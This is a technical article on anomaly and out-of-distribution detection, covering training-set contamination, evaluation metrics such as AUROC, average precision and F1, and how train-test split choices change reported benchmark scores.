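# Training-set contamination and evaluation splits in anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

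## What anomaly detectors learn from

Anomaly detection means finding observations that deviate considerably from some idea of what is normal, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked part on an assembly line, or an intruder's login in a server log. Anomalies tend to be rare and of kinds nobody has listed beforehand, so developers can seldom collect enough of them to train an ordinary classifier. Instead, they usually fit a model to normal data and flag whatever it fits badly. Developers of monitors for language models face much the same problem, because their monitors have to detect rare unsafe outputs among many acceptable ones.

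The data used to build that model of the normal matters a lot. It may contain only normal examples, or it may also include some unnoticed anomalies, which researchers call contamination. The term has a separate meaning for language models, where it refers to a model having seen its benchmark's answers.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A detector gives each example an anomaly score, and a higher score means that the example looks less like the normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of normal examples and $p^+(x)$ its density at a point $x$. Anomalies are the points where $p^+(x)$ falls below some small cut-off, and $s(x) = -\log p^+(x)$ is a natural score because it rises as the density falls. This only works if normal data are concentrated in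 a limited region of the space of possible examples (the "concentration assumption"). Anomalies may lie anywhere outside that region.

In practice nobody knows $p^+$, so some detectors estimate it. Others draw a boundary around the normal data, as one-class support vector machines do, or learn to compress and reconstruct normal examples and use the reconstruction error as the score. The score need not be a probability, because for most purposes only the order of the scores matters.

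A detector flags every example that scores above a threshold. Suppose a bank tests a detector on ten payments, three of them fraudulent.

| Payment | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Truth | fraud | fraud | honest | honest | fraud | honest | honest | honest | honest | honest |

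The test anomaly rate, the fraction of the test set that is anomalous, is 30% here. The base rate, the fraction of payments the bank handles in practice that are anomalous, would be far lower.

With the threshold at 0.52, the detector flags payments A to D. A and B are frauds, so they are true positives (TP), while C and D are legitimate payments, so they are false positives (FP). The detector misses the fraud E, a false negative (FN), and correctly passes the other five payments, the true negatives (TN). Recall is the fraction of anomalies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of normal examples that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are anomalies, and it depends on the test anomaly rate as well as on the detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low.

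| Metric | Formula | Ten payments, threshold 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 4/7 = 0.57 |

All four numbers are for a single threshold. Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Outlier Detection*, also list the maximum F1, the best F1 that any threshold would give. For the ten payments, the maximum is 0.80, with the threshold between B and C. A bank without fraud labels could not have known to put the threshold there, so the maximum F1 overstates how well any detector will do when someone has to choose its threshold.

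The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does without a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold sweeps from high to low, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly (score $s_a$) outscores a random normal example (score $s_n$), with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_a > s_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_a = s_n)$$

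*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof for the case without ties. The width of a thin slice under the curve is the share of normal examples that score close to some value $t$, and its height is the share of anomalies that score above $t$. Width times height, added up over all $t$, is the chance that the anomaly scores higher in a random pair of one anomaly and one normal example. The ten payments make 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. A and B each outscore all seven honest payments and E outscores five, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5.

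Average precision goes down the ranking from the top and notes the precision each time it reaches an anomaly. The documentation page scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, from a widely used Python library for machine learning, defines it as a weighted sum. Lower the threshold step by step, and let step $k$ bring recall from $r_{k-1}$ to $r_k$ and leave precision at $q_k$. Then

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k q_k\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

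so precision counts only where recall grows. The frauds sit at ranks 1, 2 and 5, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87. Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead, which is nearly the same thing, though joining the points of that curve with straight lines can give too optimistic a figure.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, bring the two areas into a common form. Place the threshold $t$ at the score of a random anomaly, and write $\text{FPR}(t)$ for the false-positive rate there, $F(t)$ for the fraction of all examples flagged there and $\pi$ for the test anomaly rate. Then

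$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

AUROC gives every false positive the same weight, while AUPRC divides that weight by the fraction of examples flagged at that threshold, so false positives near the top of the ranking lower the score most. McDermott and colleagues use this to argue against the common belief that AUPRC is simply the better metric when positives are rare. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes do the most harm.

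Some work treats anomalies as the positive class, but the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses normal examples instead. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect average precision. For example, the same ranking of ten payments gets 0.87 with fraud as the positive class and 0.96 with legitimate payments as the positive class. Under the survey's convention, the popular metric FPR@TPR95 is the fraction of anomalies that the detector wrongly accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal examples.

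### Training settings and their names

*ICLAD* (Wei and Armanfard, 2026) describes training settings by the label on each training example, which is 0 for normal, 1 for anomalous, or blank. In normal-only training, also known as one-class classification or novelty detection, every label is 0. With unlabelled data, every label is blank, and an unknown share of the examples may be anomalies. If a few known anomalies are available, they are labelled 1, and the remaining examples are either left blank, as in *ICLAD*, or presumed normal. A training set can also be fully labelled, but Ruff and colleagues regard that as close to ordinary classification and warn that labelled anomalies rarely represent everything that isn't normal.

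The difference between data labelled normal and unlabelled data can be small. Somebody has to have checked the normal labels, and Ruff and colleagues think that data known with confidence to be entirely normal are rare. People usually have data that they only assume to be mostly normal, which for modelling purposes are unlabelled.

Assuming that training data is all normal can make detection worse, as an experiment by Wei and Armanfard shows. They trained a neural network, ICLAD, on millions of synthetic detection tasks. Given a new training set, it scores new examples without further fitting. They trained one version on normal-only tasks and another on a mix of all three settings. With real normal-only training data, both versions average an AUROC of 84.0 out of 100. With unlabelled, possibly contaminated training data, the normal-only version gets 68.3 and the mixed version 75.2.

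Researchers use conflicting names for these settings. Training only on normal data is called "semi-supervised" in scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, *PaAno* (2026), *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025), and *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025). It is called "unsupervised" in Patra and Ben Taieb's *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) and in *H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (2025). Wei and Armanfard use "unsupervised" only for unlabelled data and "semi-supervised" for data with some labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues call the use of "semi-supervised" for normal-only data "confusing terminology", while *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) objects that the literature often applies "unsupervised" to methods that train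 exclusively on normal data. To find out whether a training set could have contained anomalies, a reader has to check how the researchers built it.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* uses "unsupervised" in yet another sense, to describe an evaluation without separate training and test sets. In transductive evaluation, the detector scores the same unlabelled examples it was fitted on, which suits someone cleaning a fixed dataset. People who must judge new cases as they arrive need held-out evaluation, in which the detector scores examples that were not used to fit it.

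One algorithm can give different answers in the two. Local outlier factor, a classic method, compares the density of data around a point with the density around the point's nearest neighbours. By default scikit-learn offers it only as a single step that fits and judges the same data. A separate novelty mode handles new examples, and the documentation warns users not to run that mode on the training examples, because the results would be wrong. (A training example that the software takes for a new one would find itself, at distance zero, among its own neighbours.)

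Some protocols train on only part of the data they test on. For unlabelled data, Wei and Armanfard train on a bootstrap sample (random draws with replacement from the full dataset) and test on the full dataset. If the sample is as large as the dataset, about 63% of the test examples, including anomalies, also appear in training.

### Where anomalies get in

The standard model of contaminated training data is a mixture. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ an example comes from the normal distribution $P^+$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ from an anomaly distribution $P^-$:

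$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P^+ + \varepsilon\,P^-$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the training contamination, and setting it to zero gives normal-only training. A detector that estimates density from such data estimates the density of the mixture, so a spot where anomalies gather looks more normal to it than it should. Patra and Ben Taieb note that studies of contamination typically try values from 0% to 20%. As a guide to what is realistic they point to ADBench, a benchmark collection of 57 datasets: nearly 70% of these contain fewer than 10% anomalies, and the median is 5%. (Beware of the word here too. Many papers use "contamination rate" for the test anomaly rate, and in scikit-learn "contamination" is a setting with which the user moves the threshold.)

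Hidden anomalies in the training set change the detector's scores. The new scores might rank the ten payments differently, which can change any of the metrics, including AUROC.

Developers often set the threshold on separate data, the calibration set. Anomalies hiding there leave the ranking as it was, and AUROC and average precision along with it. They move the threshold, and Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out in which direction. Their rule gives a new example $x$ a p-value from its rank among $n$ calibration examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$:

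$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flags it if $\hat{p} \le \alpha$. With clean calibration data the false-positive rate is then at most $\alpha$. Take 99 calibration payments and $\alpha = 0.02$. The rule flags a new payment if at most one of the 99 scores as high. Now let three of the 99 be unnoticed frauds with the top three scores. To get flagged, a new payment has to outscore at least two of them, which hardly any honest payment will do, and not many frauds either.

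For $n_0$ normal and $n_1$ anomalous calibration examples, Bashari and colleagues prove that

$$\text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1 - \alpha - \mathbb{E}[\hat{F}_1]\right)$$

where $\hat{F}_1$ is the fraction of the calibration anomalies that score at or below the threshold. The bracket is positive as soon as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of those anomalies, on average, score above the threshold, which any half-decent detector should manage. The rule then raises fewer false alarms than its user asked for and pays for it in recall. If the detector gives anomalies unusually low scores, perhaps because an adversary has designed them that way, the guarantee can fail and false positives can exceed $\alpha$.

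In six image tests they ran with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate averaged 0.8% when 1% of the calibration set was anomalous, 0.5% at 3% and 0.4% at 5%. Removing the anomalies from the calibration set multiplied recall by 1.17, 1.55 and 1.96 respectively. The detector and the contamination in its training data were the same in both arms, so the gain came entirely from the change to the calibration set.

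The test set is meant to contain anomalies. Under held-out evaluation, their number does not affect the scores or the threshold, only the metrics that depend on the test anomaly rate. Under transductive evaluation, it can affect the scores and threshold too, because any anomaly added to the test set is also added to the training set. Wrong labels are a different problem. If a fraud in the test set is labeled "honest", detecting it counts as a false positive.

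### The relation to out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from a model's training distribution, which is called the in-distribution. The term dates from 2017 and developed in work on classifiers. For example, Yang and colleagues write that a food classifier should reject a selfie instead of assigning it to a dish. Their survey treats OOD detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition (classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones) as variants of one problem. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) likewise describes all five as defining an in-distribution and looking for samples outside it.

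The variants differ in their training data and in what else the system must do. An anomaly detector treats all the normal data as a single class. An OOD detector is usually added to a classifier with several labelled classes, can use those labels, and must not reduce the classifier's accuracy. It looks mostly for new kinds of things, such as an unfamiliar object, and less for familiar things in a new style. Outlier detection has no separate training set and finds the deviant examples within a contaminated dataset.

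A typical anomaly detection benchmark treats one handwritten digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A typical OOD benchmark trains the model on CIFAR-10 and takes its OOD examples from another dataset with no classes in common, such as photographs of house numbers.

Hidden anomalies are less of a concern in OOD detection because the training sets come with class labels, but training data can still be mixed in other ways. Some methods learn from the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, which include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Others use outlier exposure, which means training on a large auxiliary collection of presumed outliers. Ruff and colleagues point out that such a collection may also contain normal examples.

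## How the train-test split changes the reported score

Benchmark datasets for anomaly detection usually come as a single labelled collection of normal examples and anomalies. To train on normal examples only, researchers split the collection into training and test sets and remove the anomalies from the training set. Papers differ in what they do with the removed anomalies, and this choice changes the anomaly rate in the test set.

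### Discarding, recycling and balancing

*Anomaly Detection* (Fourure, Javaid and colleagues, 2021) writes out two of the usual split procedures as algorithms. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues, 2022) names both and describes another.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and splits them into two halves with 450 honest payments and 50 frauds each. It trains its detector on honest payments only, so it must remove the 50 frauds from the training half. If it throws them away (discarding), the test half is unchanged and its anomaly rate is 10%, the same as in the whole collection. If it moves them into the test half (recycling), the test set has 450 honest payments and 100 frauds, and the rate rises to 18%. The bank can also build a balanced test set, for example with 100 of each, which has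 a rate of 50%.

The recycled rate also depends on how many normal examples the bank keeps for testing. If a fraction $\rho$ of the whole collection is anomalous and a fraction $\beta$ of the normal examples goes into the test set, then

$$\pi = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \beta(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the test anomaly rate from 18% to 53%, because the test set contains the same frauds but fewer legitimate payments.

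Still, the scarcity of anomalies is a good reason to recycle them, since an estimate of recall from 100 frauds is steadier than one from 50. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) also point out in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that a random subset can miss whole types of anomaly, as happens with some ADBench datasets.

### Precision as a function of the test anomaly rate

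Take a test set of $N$ examples with anomaly rate $\pi$, and a detector with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. The test set has $\pi N$ anomalies, of which the detector flags $r\pi N$. It has $(1-\pi)N$ normal examples, of which the detector flags $f(1-\pi)N$. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ don't depend on the test set's class mix, because each is measured on only one class. Here is one detector, with $r = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, on three test sets of 10,000 examples each.

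| Test anomaly rate | Anomalies flagged | Normal examples flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

F1 follows precision down. In terms of the same quantities it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} f}$$

Average precision also rises with $\pi$. A given ranking has a fixed false-positive rate at each level of recall, so a higher $\pi$ raises precision at every level.

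The formula also gives the score for a detector that flags everything. Its recall and false-positive rate are both 1, its precision is $\pi$, and its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.02 at an anomaly rate of 1%. An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

(Anyone who looks up the derivation in Fourure and colleagues should know of a misprint. They write $p^+$ for recall and $p^-$ for the probability that the detector classifies a normal example correctly, which makes the false-positive rate $1-p^-$. They count the false positives correctly, but their precision formula has $p^-$ where $1-p^-$ belongs. With that formula the detector above would have a precision of 0.49 on the balanced test set. Their conclusion, that precision rises with the anomaly rate, is right either way.)

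### One detector, four F1 scores

Fourure and colleagues tested this with a one-class support vector machine at its default settings, running each experiment 100 times. They used three datasets common in the field: Arrhythmia (452 examples, 14.6% anomalies), Thyroid (3,772 examples, 2.5% anomalies) and KDDCUP (494,020 network connections, 19.7% anomalies). Most KDDCUP connections are attacks, so researchers conventionally treat the ordinary traffic as the anomalies.

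The KDDCUP results are below. The anomaly rates and the bottom row follow from the formulas above.

| KDDCUP | Discard, 20% for testing | Recycle, 20% for testing | Recycle, 5% for testing | Recycle, 5%, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test anomaly rate | 20% | 55% | 83% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.102 | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.971 |
| Average precision | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| AUROC | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
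| F1 from flagging everything | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Switching from discarding to recycling changes both the split and the threshold rule. When discarding, Fourure and colleagues set the threshold on the training part before removing its anomalies, so that the number of examples flagged equals the number of anomalies. Recycling leaves no anomalies in the training part, so they set the threshold the same way on the test set. Shrinking the test share from 20% to 5% changes only the split. In the last column, the split stays the same, but the threshold is the one that gives the highest F1 on the test set.

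A detector that flags exactly as many examples as there are anomalies makes one false alarm for each anomaly it misses, so its precision, recall and F1 are equal. One can therefore read the recall $r$ off the table and calculate the false-positive rate as $\pi(1-r)/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the anomaly rate. For the discarding column, this assumes that the threshold flags about the same share of the test part as of the training part, which is reasonable with so many examples. Fourure and colleagues point out that if a paper reports the same number for precision, recall and F1, its threshold very probably came from the true anomaly rate.

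| KDDCUP | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard, 20% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Recycle, 20% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Recycle, 5% | 0.94 | 0.29 |

These three points lie on practically the same ROC curve. About 22% of the normal examples score higher than nine in ten anomalies, and nearly all the anomalies score within a narrow range just below them. Under discarding, the detector can flag only a fifth of the test set, so the threshold falls among those high-scoring normal examples, where random guessing would do better. Under recycling, it must flag 55%, and the threshold drops below them. Recycling therefore raises F1 both by lowering the threshold and by putting more anomalies among the flagged examples. If the threshold were lowered but anomalies still made up 19.7% of the test set, F1 would be about 0.52.

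Fourure and colleagues make the same point for the general case by adding one anomaly to the test set and resetting the threshold. If the new anomaly scores above the old threshold, nothing else changes. If it scores below, the threshold drops to include one more example, which may be an anomaly that a fixed threshold would have missed.

On Arrhythmia, F1 rose from 0.451 to 0.715, 0.867 and then 0.888, and on Thyroid it rose from 0.446 to 0.647, 0.781 and then 0.803. AUROC stayed near 0.80 on Arrhythmia and 0.93 on Thyroid. The detector's F1 of 0.867 on the 5% version of Arrhythmia is no better than flagging every example, which would score about 0.87.

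F1 also can't be used to judge which dataset is harder. KDDCUP has the lowest F1 of the three datasets under discarding and the highest under recycling, but its AUROC is the lowest throughout. Fourure and colleagues produced the same reversal with artificial data. They drew normal points from a two-dimensional bell curve and placed the anomalies on a noisy circle around it, with a radius of 2.5 for an easy task and 2.1 for a hard one. By changing only the share of anomalies, they got a higher F1 on the hard task than on the easy one.

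Recycling did make AUROC steadier. On Arrhythmia, with a 20% test share, the standard deviation of AUROC over the 100 runs fell from 0.065 with discarding to 0.020 with recycling. With recycling and a 5% test share, which leaves about 19 normal examples for testing, it rose to 0.042.

### Twelve methods, several protocols

These effects matter more because researchers don't all use the same split, as Alvarez and colleagues found when they reviewed the papers behind twelve popular methods. DAGMM, ALAD and DSEBM are all neural-network detectors, but the DAGMM and ALAD papers recycle the anomalies, while the DSEBM paper discards them. The DROCC paper balances the test set, and the SOM-DAGMM paper trains on half of the anomalies instead of on normal data. The ALAD paper even compares its own results, obtained by recycling, with results that earlier researchers obtained by discarding.

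Papers also differ in how they choose the threshold and which class they treat as positive. The DAGMM and ALAD papers set the threshold from the test set's anomaly rate, while the NeuTraLAD paper searches for the best threshold. The DROCC and SOM-DAGMM papers compute F1 for the normal class, which is far more common and easier to score well on. Some papers rescale the features of every dataset, while others do so for only some datasets.

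Published scores for one method can therefore differ widely. On Thyroid, the paper that introduced DSEBM reported an F1 of 0.84 for the variant DSEBM-r. A later comparison by other researchers reported less than 0.2, and Alvarez and colleagues got 0.24. They suspect the difference comes from how anomalies in the test set were handled, but the papers do not give enough detail to confirm this. DROCC's published F1 of 0.78 on Thyroid fell to 0.49 when Alvarez and colleagues counted anomalies as the positive class. (Their results table gives 0.62 for what should be the same quantity.) The DROCC paper also used a different split, so the change of class may not explain the whole drop.

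In the paper's own comparison, every method was trained on half of the normal examples and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies. Anomalies were the positive class, and each method's threshold was chosen to maximise its F1. Several deep methods lost their lead, and on Arrhythmia and Thyroid, the one-class support vector machine and local outlier factor beat most of the deep methods.

### AUROC or average precision?

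Fourure and colleagues conclude that researchers should recycle the anomalies and report AUROC alone, because it doesn't depend on the test anomaly rate, needs no threshold and is the same whichever class counts as positive. Alvarez and colleagues agree about recycling but consider AUROC too optimistic when anomalies are rare. They prefer F1, precision, recall and AUPRC, which is nearly the same as average precision, and recommend giving every method the same test set so that the anomaly rate can't favour any of them.

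Their results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a set of 16 million simulated network connections, help in judging the dispute. When half of the normal connections are in the test set, about 29% of the test connections are anomalies.

| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep autoencoder | 0.679 | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.882 | 0.689 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.756 | 0.551 | 0.638 | 0.834 | 0.727 |
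| DROCC | 0.296 | 0.996 | 0.456 | 0.511 | 0.296 |
| One-class SVM | 0.925 | 0.306 | 0.454 | 0.646 | 0.482 |
| DSEBM-r | 0.422 | 0.393 | 0.407 | 0.727 | 0.398 |
| Flagging everything | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

F1 puts DROCC level with the one-class support vector machine and ahead of DSEBM-r. But DROCC has learned nothing here. Its AUROC is at chance, and its precision and recall are those of flagging everything. Alvarez and colleagues read its recall of 0.996 as a sign that it misses few attacks, which is true only in the sense that it misses few of anything. (DSEBM-r's 0.407 is odd as well. The best threshold can't do worse than flagging everything, which scores 0.45, so the search for the best threshold must have missed it.)

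AUROC ranks DROCC correctly, but it places DSEBM-r above the support vector machine, which is the wrong order for a user who can handle only a few alarms. By the precision formula, the support vector machine catches 31% of the attacks while flagging about 1% of normal traffic, and DSEBM-r catches 39% while flagging about 22%. A security team could work with the first false-alarm rate but not the second. AUPRC ranks the support vector machine higher, at 0.482 against 0.398 for DSEBM-r.

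Fourure and colleagues' own KDDCUP detector is an even stronger argument against relying on AUROC alone. It finds at most a tenth of the anomalies at any false-positive rate up to about 0.2, even though its AUROC of 0.74 looks adequate. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) warn about such degenerate curves in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* They report that antivirus developers tolerate false-positive rates of about 1 in 10,000 or less. AUROC is an average over all false-positive rates, nearly all of which are far higher than that.

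The evidence that Alvarez and colleagues bring against AUROC is weaker than it looks, because AUROC and AUPRC have different chance levels. They cite the autoencoder's drop from 0.882 in AUROC to 0.689 in AUPRC, and DSEBM-r's drop from 0.727 to 0.398, as proof that AUROC is optimistic. On this test set, chance level is 0.50 for AUROC and 0.29 for AUPRC, so some drop is expected. If both metrics are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the autoencoder scores 0.76 in AUROC and 0.56 in AUPRC, and DSEBM-r scores 0.45 and 0.15. A gap remains, mostly because AUPRC gives more weight to false positives at the top of the ranking.

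*Resolving power* (2023) recounts a proof from 2006 that AUROC and AUPRC rank two detectors the same way when one detector's curve lies above the other's throughout. When the curves cross, the two metrics can disagree, and AUPRC favours the detector that does better at low false-positive rates.

One can see why by repairing a single mistake. Take a ranking with $n_1$ anomalies and $n_0$ normal examples, and swap a normal example at rank $k$ with the anomaly right below it. AUROC rises by $1/(n_1 n_0)$ wherever in the ranking this happens. If $j$ anomalies rank higher than both, average precision rises by

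$$\frac{j+1}{n_1\,k(k+1)}$$

which is normally much larger near the top. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that the higher of two mistakes always matters more to AUPRC. It usually does, though not always. (In a ranking of ten normal examples, nine anomalies, one normal example and one anomaly, fixing the lower mistake gains more.) They think AUPRC suits cases where false alarms are expensive, and that without a particular use in mind there is no reason to value one repair above another. Röchner and colleagues give similar advice, with intrusion detection as a case for AUPRC and medical diagnosis as a case for AUROC.

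AUPRC has its own drawback, which is that it can favor groups with higher anomaly rates. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. They made small random changes to the scores and kept whichever change most improved the overall metric. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. A bank that chose its fraud detector by AUPRC could therefore serve its low-fraud customers worse without seeing this in the overall AUPRC.

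Several researchers have tried to remove precision's dependence on the split. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry et al., 2019) replaces the test set's anomaly rate $\pi$ in the precision formula with a reference rate $\pi_0$. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, this gave nearly the same values as deleting examples at random until the anomaly rate was $\pi_0$, without the 1,000 random draws used for the deletion method.

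Calibrated AUPRC is only as useful as the choice of $\pi_0$. On four datasets with under 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues set $\pi_0$ to 0.5 and found that the resulting model rankings were closer to AUROC's than to ordinary AUPRC's. So $\pi_0$ should be close to the anomaly rate expected in use, which may be very low for a monitor of rare unsafe outputs.

A simpler correction subtracts the chance level. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) recommends adjusted average precision, $(\text{AP}-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, for comparing datasets with different shares of outliers $\pi$. This removes only part of the split's effect. Fourure and colleagues' adjusted KDDCUP scores are 0.13, 0.23 and 0.24 for the three splits, and the Thyroid scores still rise from 0.48 to 0.68 and 0.82, with the same kind of detector on the same data.

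Škvára and colleagues instead suggest recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, or the area under just the leftmost part of the ROC curve. Both measures would have revealed the KDDCUP detector's weakness, and they don't depend on the test anomaly rate. However, they require many normal test examples. Only 19 remain in the 5% version of Arrhythmia, so the lowest nonzero false-positive rate that can be observed is about 5%.

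On balance, both groups are right about the fault in the other's metric. A common test set allows a fair comparison of methods on one dataset, but average precision on Thyroid still can't be compared with average precision on KDDCUP, or with average precision from a paper that kept a different share of normal data for testing. AUROC can be compared in both cases, but it gives little information about performance at low false-positive rates. If papers reported AUROC together with recall at a stated false-positive rate, readers could calculate precision for any anomaly rate.

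### What papers did in 2025 and 2026

Neither protocol has become the standard, though recycling is common and most papers report AUROC along with something else.

The protocol for *EngineAD* (2026), a dataset of vehicle engine faults, trains on 70% of the normal segments, tests on the remaining 30% plus all the anomalies, and measures F1. Fourure and colleagues warned about this combination. The threshold comes from training scores, but F1 still cannot be compared between vehicles with different shares of faults. *VAE-Inf* (2026) reports AUROC, AUPRC and F1, and sets the threshold for F1 from the known share of anomalies, so on a credit card dataset it flags the top 0.17%. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also uses F1 as its main metric, but fixes the threshold on separate labelled validation data before testing.

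*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, is closer to the approach of Fourure and colleagues. Its main metric is AUROC and its secondary metric is AUPRC, on a balanced comparison where chance is about 0.5 for both. Calibration has also found some use. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), on controlling language models through their internal features, reports F1 at a fixed reference rate.

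*Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) trains its detectors once on all the data and once on normal data only, and describes both average precision and AUROC as "independent of contamination". This is correct if it means that neither metric needs a threshold, but average precision, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set.

Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, follow Fourure and colleagues most closely. They ran 18 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets, with AUROC as the main metric and average precision in an appendix. For normal-only training, they put every anomaly into the test set. For contaminated training, they used a stratified split, which keeps the same anomaly rate in the training and test sets. Average precision is therefore not comparable between the two settings. For COPOD, a classic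 statistical detector, mean AUROC was 74.4 out of 100 with contaminated training data and 74.5 with clean data, while mean average precision rose from 35.7 to 58.3. A reader who saw only the average precision would conclude that clean training data greatly improve COPOD's performance.

Recycling can also leave very few normal examples in the test set. Bershtman and Cohen build clean training sets from normal examples equal in number to up to 70% of the whole dataset, and they lower that share in steps when there are too few normal examples. SpamBase, where 39.9% of the examples are anomalies, ends up with four normal test examples and nearly 1,700 anomalies, so random scores would get an average precision above 0.99. AUROC still has the right expected value, but each run's figure is based on only four normal emails.

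The choice of split can also affect AUROC, which is independent of the test anomaly rate only if the detector scores each example separately. Bershtman and Cohen note that four of the detectors, including COPOD and SOD, compute some statistics from the whole test batch. With clean training data, SOD's AUROC fell from 69.1 to 58.7, when one would expect it to rise, probably because the recycled test batch contained so many anomalies that they looked ordinary. SOD's average precision still rose from 28.9 to 44.2 because the higher anomaly rate outweighed the worse ranking.

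Duplicate examples also inflate the reported score. Before the split, ADBench's official code enlarges every dataset of fewer than 1,000 examples to exactly 1,000 by sampling with replacement. Bershtman and Cohen found that this affects twelve of the 47 datasets. In the normal-only setting, an average of 91.5% of the normal test examples in those twelve have an identical copy in the training set. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training example finds the copy at distance zero and gives the test example the lowest possible anomaly score. The anomalies have no copies in the training set, so they are easier to separate from the normal examples than they should be, and AUROC rises.

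## What stands in for anomalies in the test set

Real anomalies are scarce, so researchers mostly test detectors on substitutes, and success on those may not carry over to real faults or frauds. Changing the kind of anomaly in a test set can move AUROC from near perfect to worse than chance. The share of anomalies affects precision but not AUROC, at least for detectors that score each example separately.

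### Held-out classes, other datasets and real faults

Researchers often take a classification dataset, train on some classes as normal, and use the rest as anomalies. In a leave-one-class-out split, one of the $K$ classes is anomalous and the other $K-1$ together make up the normal data. In a one-class-versus-rest split, one class is normal and the other $K-1$ are anomalous. Researchers usually repeat the experiment $K$ times, once for each class, and average the results.

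These are different tasks. A detector trained only on horses learns a narrow range of normal images, while one trained on nine kinds of object has to treat all nine as normal and still detect a tenth. The test anomaly rate also differs, so average precision can't be compared between them. CIFAR-10's full test set has ten equally large classes, so the rate is 10% if one class is anomalous and 90% if nine are.

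The main alternative is to take the anomalies from a different dataset. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual pairings. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, "near-OOD" images come from similar datasets with other classes, such as CIFAR-100, and "far-OOD" images come from very different ones, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. This provides plenty of test images, but two datasets can differ in much more than their classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that a detector may exploit such differences, for example in how the photographs were collected, without recognising that an object is unfamiliar.

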